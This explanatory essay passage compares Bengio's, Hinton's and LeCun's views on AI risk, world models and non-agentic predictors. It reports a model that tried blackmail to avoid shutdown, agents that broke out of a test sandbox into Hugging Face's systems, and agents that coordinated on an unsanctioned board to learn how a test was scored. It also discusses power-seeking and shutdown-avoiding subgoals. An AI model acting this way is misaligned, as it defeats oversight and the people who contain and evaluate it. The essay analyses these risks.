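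The predictor would also learn only from a fixed set of data, not from the effects of its answers. It could forecast that an answer would cause a panic, but training would not reward it for causing or preventing one. Separate code would take any actions, and a guardrail would withhold an answer if the predictor's own estimate of the risk of harm was too high.

Bengio and colleagues support this with a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

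chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training makes any of them more likely. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. If a harmful plan had to pass 30 safety checks, and the predictor had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it at each one, the plan would pass them all once in 10³⁰ attempts.

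But real networks' mistakes are often not independent. A predictor that had learned to judge danger by how official a plan sounds could approve all 30 steps of a well-written plan, much as the pneumonia detector made related mistakes by recognising hospitals. An exact Bayesian calculation offers some protection, because it takes into account every rule that fits the data and so stays uncertain when those rules disagree. But a network can only approximate that calculation, and nobody has measured C or R for a real network.

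The paper acknowledges that it gives requirements for labelling claims and facts but no finished algorithm, and that it does not cover deliberate misuse or agents that other people build on top of the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Critics doubt that a nonprofit can match the leading companies' models in time to matter. In January, Bengio said his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin", according to Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026).

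### Hinton: they understand, and that is the problem

Hinton traces his view of language models to a small network he built in 1985. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "mother", it had to output the other person, Victoria. Its inputs didn't label generations or branches of the family, but its hidden units came to represent both because they helped predict the answer. He told R&D World that he had meant the network as a theory of "how people learn what words mean", and that people understand language in much the same way as today's models. In a 2018 lecture quoted in a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), he said that such systems have a great deal of linguistic knowledge but "it wasn't put in by people".

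The strongest objection is that a child masters a language from a tiny fraction of the words that a leading model needs. This counts against the network as a theory of how people learn meanings, but it doesn't refute the claim that a trained model represents meaning much as people do.

In dig.watch's July 2025 interview *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton responded to an Apple study in which reasoning models gave up on harder puzzles. He said that some people also give up when a problem gets too hard, and we conclude that they reason poorly, not that they can't reason.

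His argument about risk starts from subgoals, such as getting to an airport in order to travel from Switzerland to North America. An agent with almost any goal can achieve more if it has more power and if nobody switches it off, so it may seek power and try to stay switched on even if nobody designed it to. He adds that identical copies of a network can learn from different data and then share what they learned by combining the changes to their weights, while people have to pass on knowledge in sentences.

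As evidence, Hinton cites a model that tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This happened in a fictional scenario that researchers designed to leave the model few other options. The test shows that such behaviour can arise without anyone training for it, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Hinton estimates a 10–20% risk that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that this figure had no scientific basis and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's reply that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The reply explains why a 10% risk would matter but gives no basis for the figure, and Hinton had told dig.watch that such numbers are "just gut feelings". He has also admitted that his 2016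 forecast that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years was wrong by a factor of about three. The argument about subgoals doesn't depend on the extinction estimate or the radiology forecast.

By November he was calling for a slowdown and saying that AI was close to developing its own successors without human help (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

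### Is predicting the next token enough?

LeCun says that text alone is not enough. Hinton does not claim that it is enough for everything. When an interviewer put LeCun's objections to him in 2025, he answered that models were getting better at reasoning and at modelling the world, and mentioned other researchers' work on understanding space. Bengio has a different complaint. He thinks a model can learn a lot about the world from text and still report what people would say instead of what is true.

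They also use "world model" in different ways. LeCun means a model that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. The family features in Hinton's 1985 network would not qualify, although they capture facts about the world. If capturing such facts is enough, next-token training clearly produces a partial world model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used an internal feature for Texas to get from Dallas to Austin.

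LeCun's case is much stronger for physical tasks, where robots still fall far short of people despite huge amounts of training data. This shortfall shows that something is missing, but not that LeCun has found it, since no JEPA has closed the gap either. A fair test would be whether his systems can learn an unfamiliar physical task from much less experience than language-based systems need.

### Where does the danger come from?

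LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried, although he has no doubt that machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain. He expects people to remain in charge, directing AI systems as they would a staff of research assistants. He said OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" when they broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems in July, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

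He is right that better isolation could have prevented the attack. But METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to do that, and it is close to what Hinton means by a subgoal. The incident doesn't show that agents would try to harm people, or that the problem can't be fixed. In October, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, which implies that weak containment is a serious danger in itself.

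Hinton and Bengio differ on the long-term remedy. Hinton wants research institutes to work out how to train AI to be benevolent, because he doubts people could control something much smarter than themselves. Bengio wants the most capable part of the system to have no goals. LeCun's design also separates predicting from acting, but its planner searches for actions that will reach a goal. By Bengio's definition, that makes the system an agent, and he would want a guardrail to check each action before the system took it.
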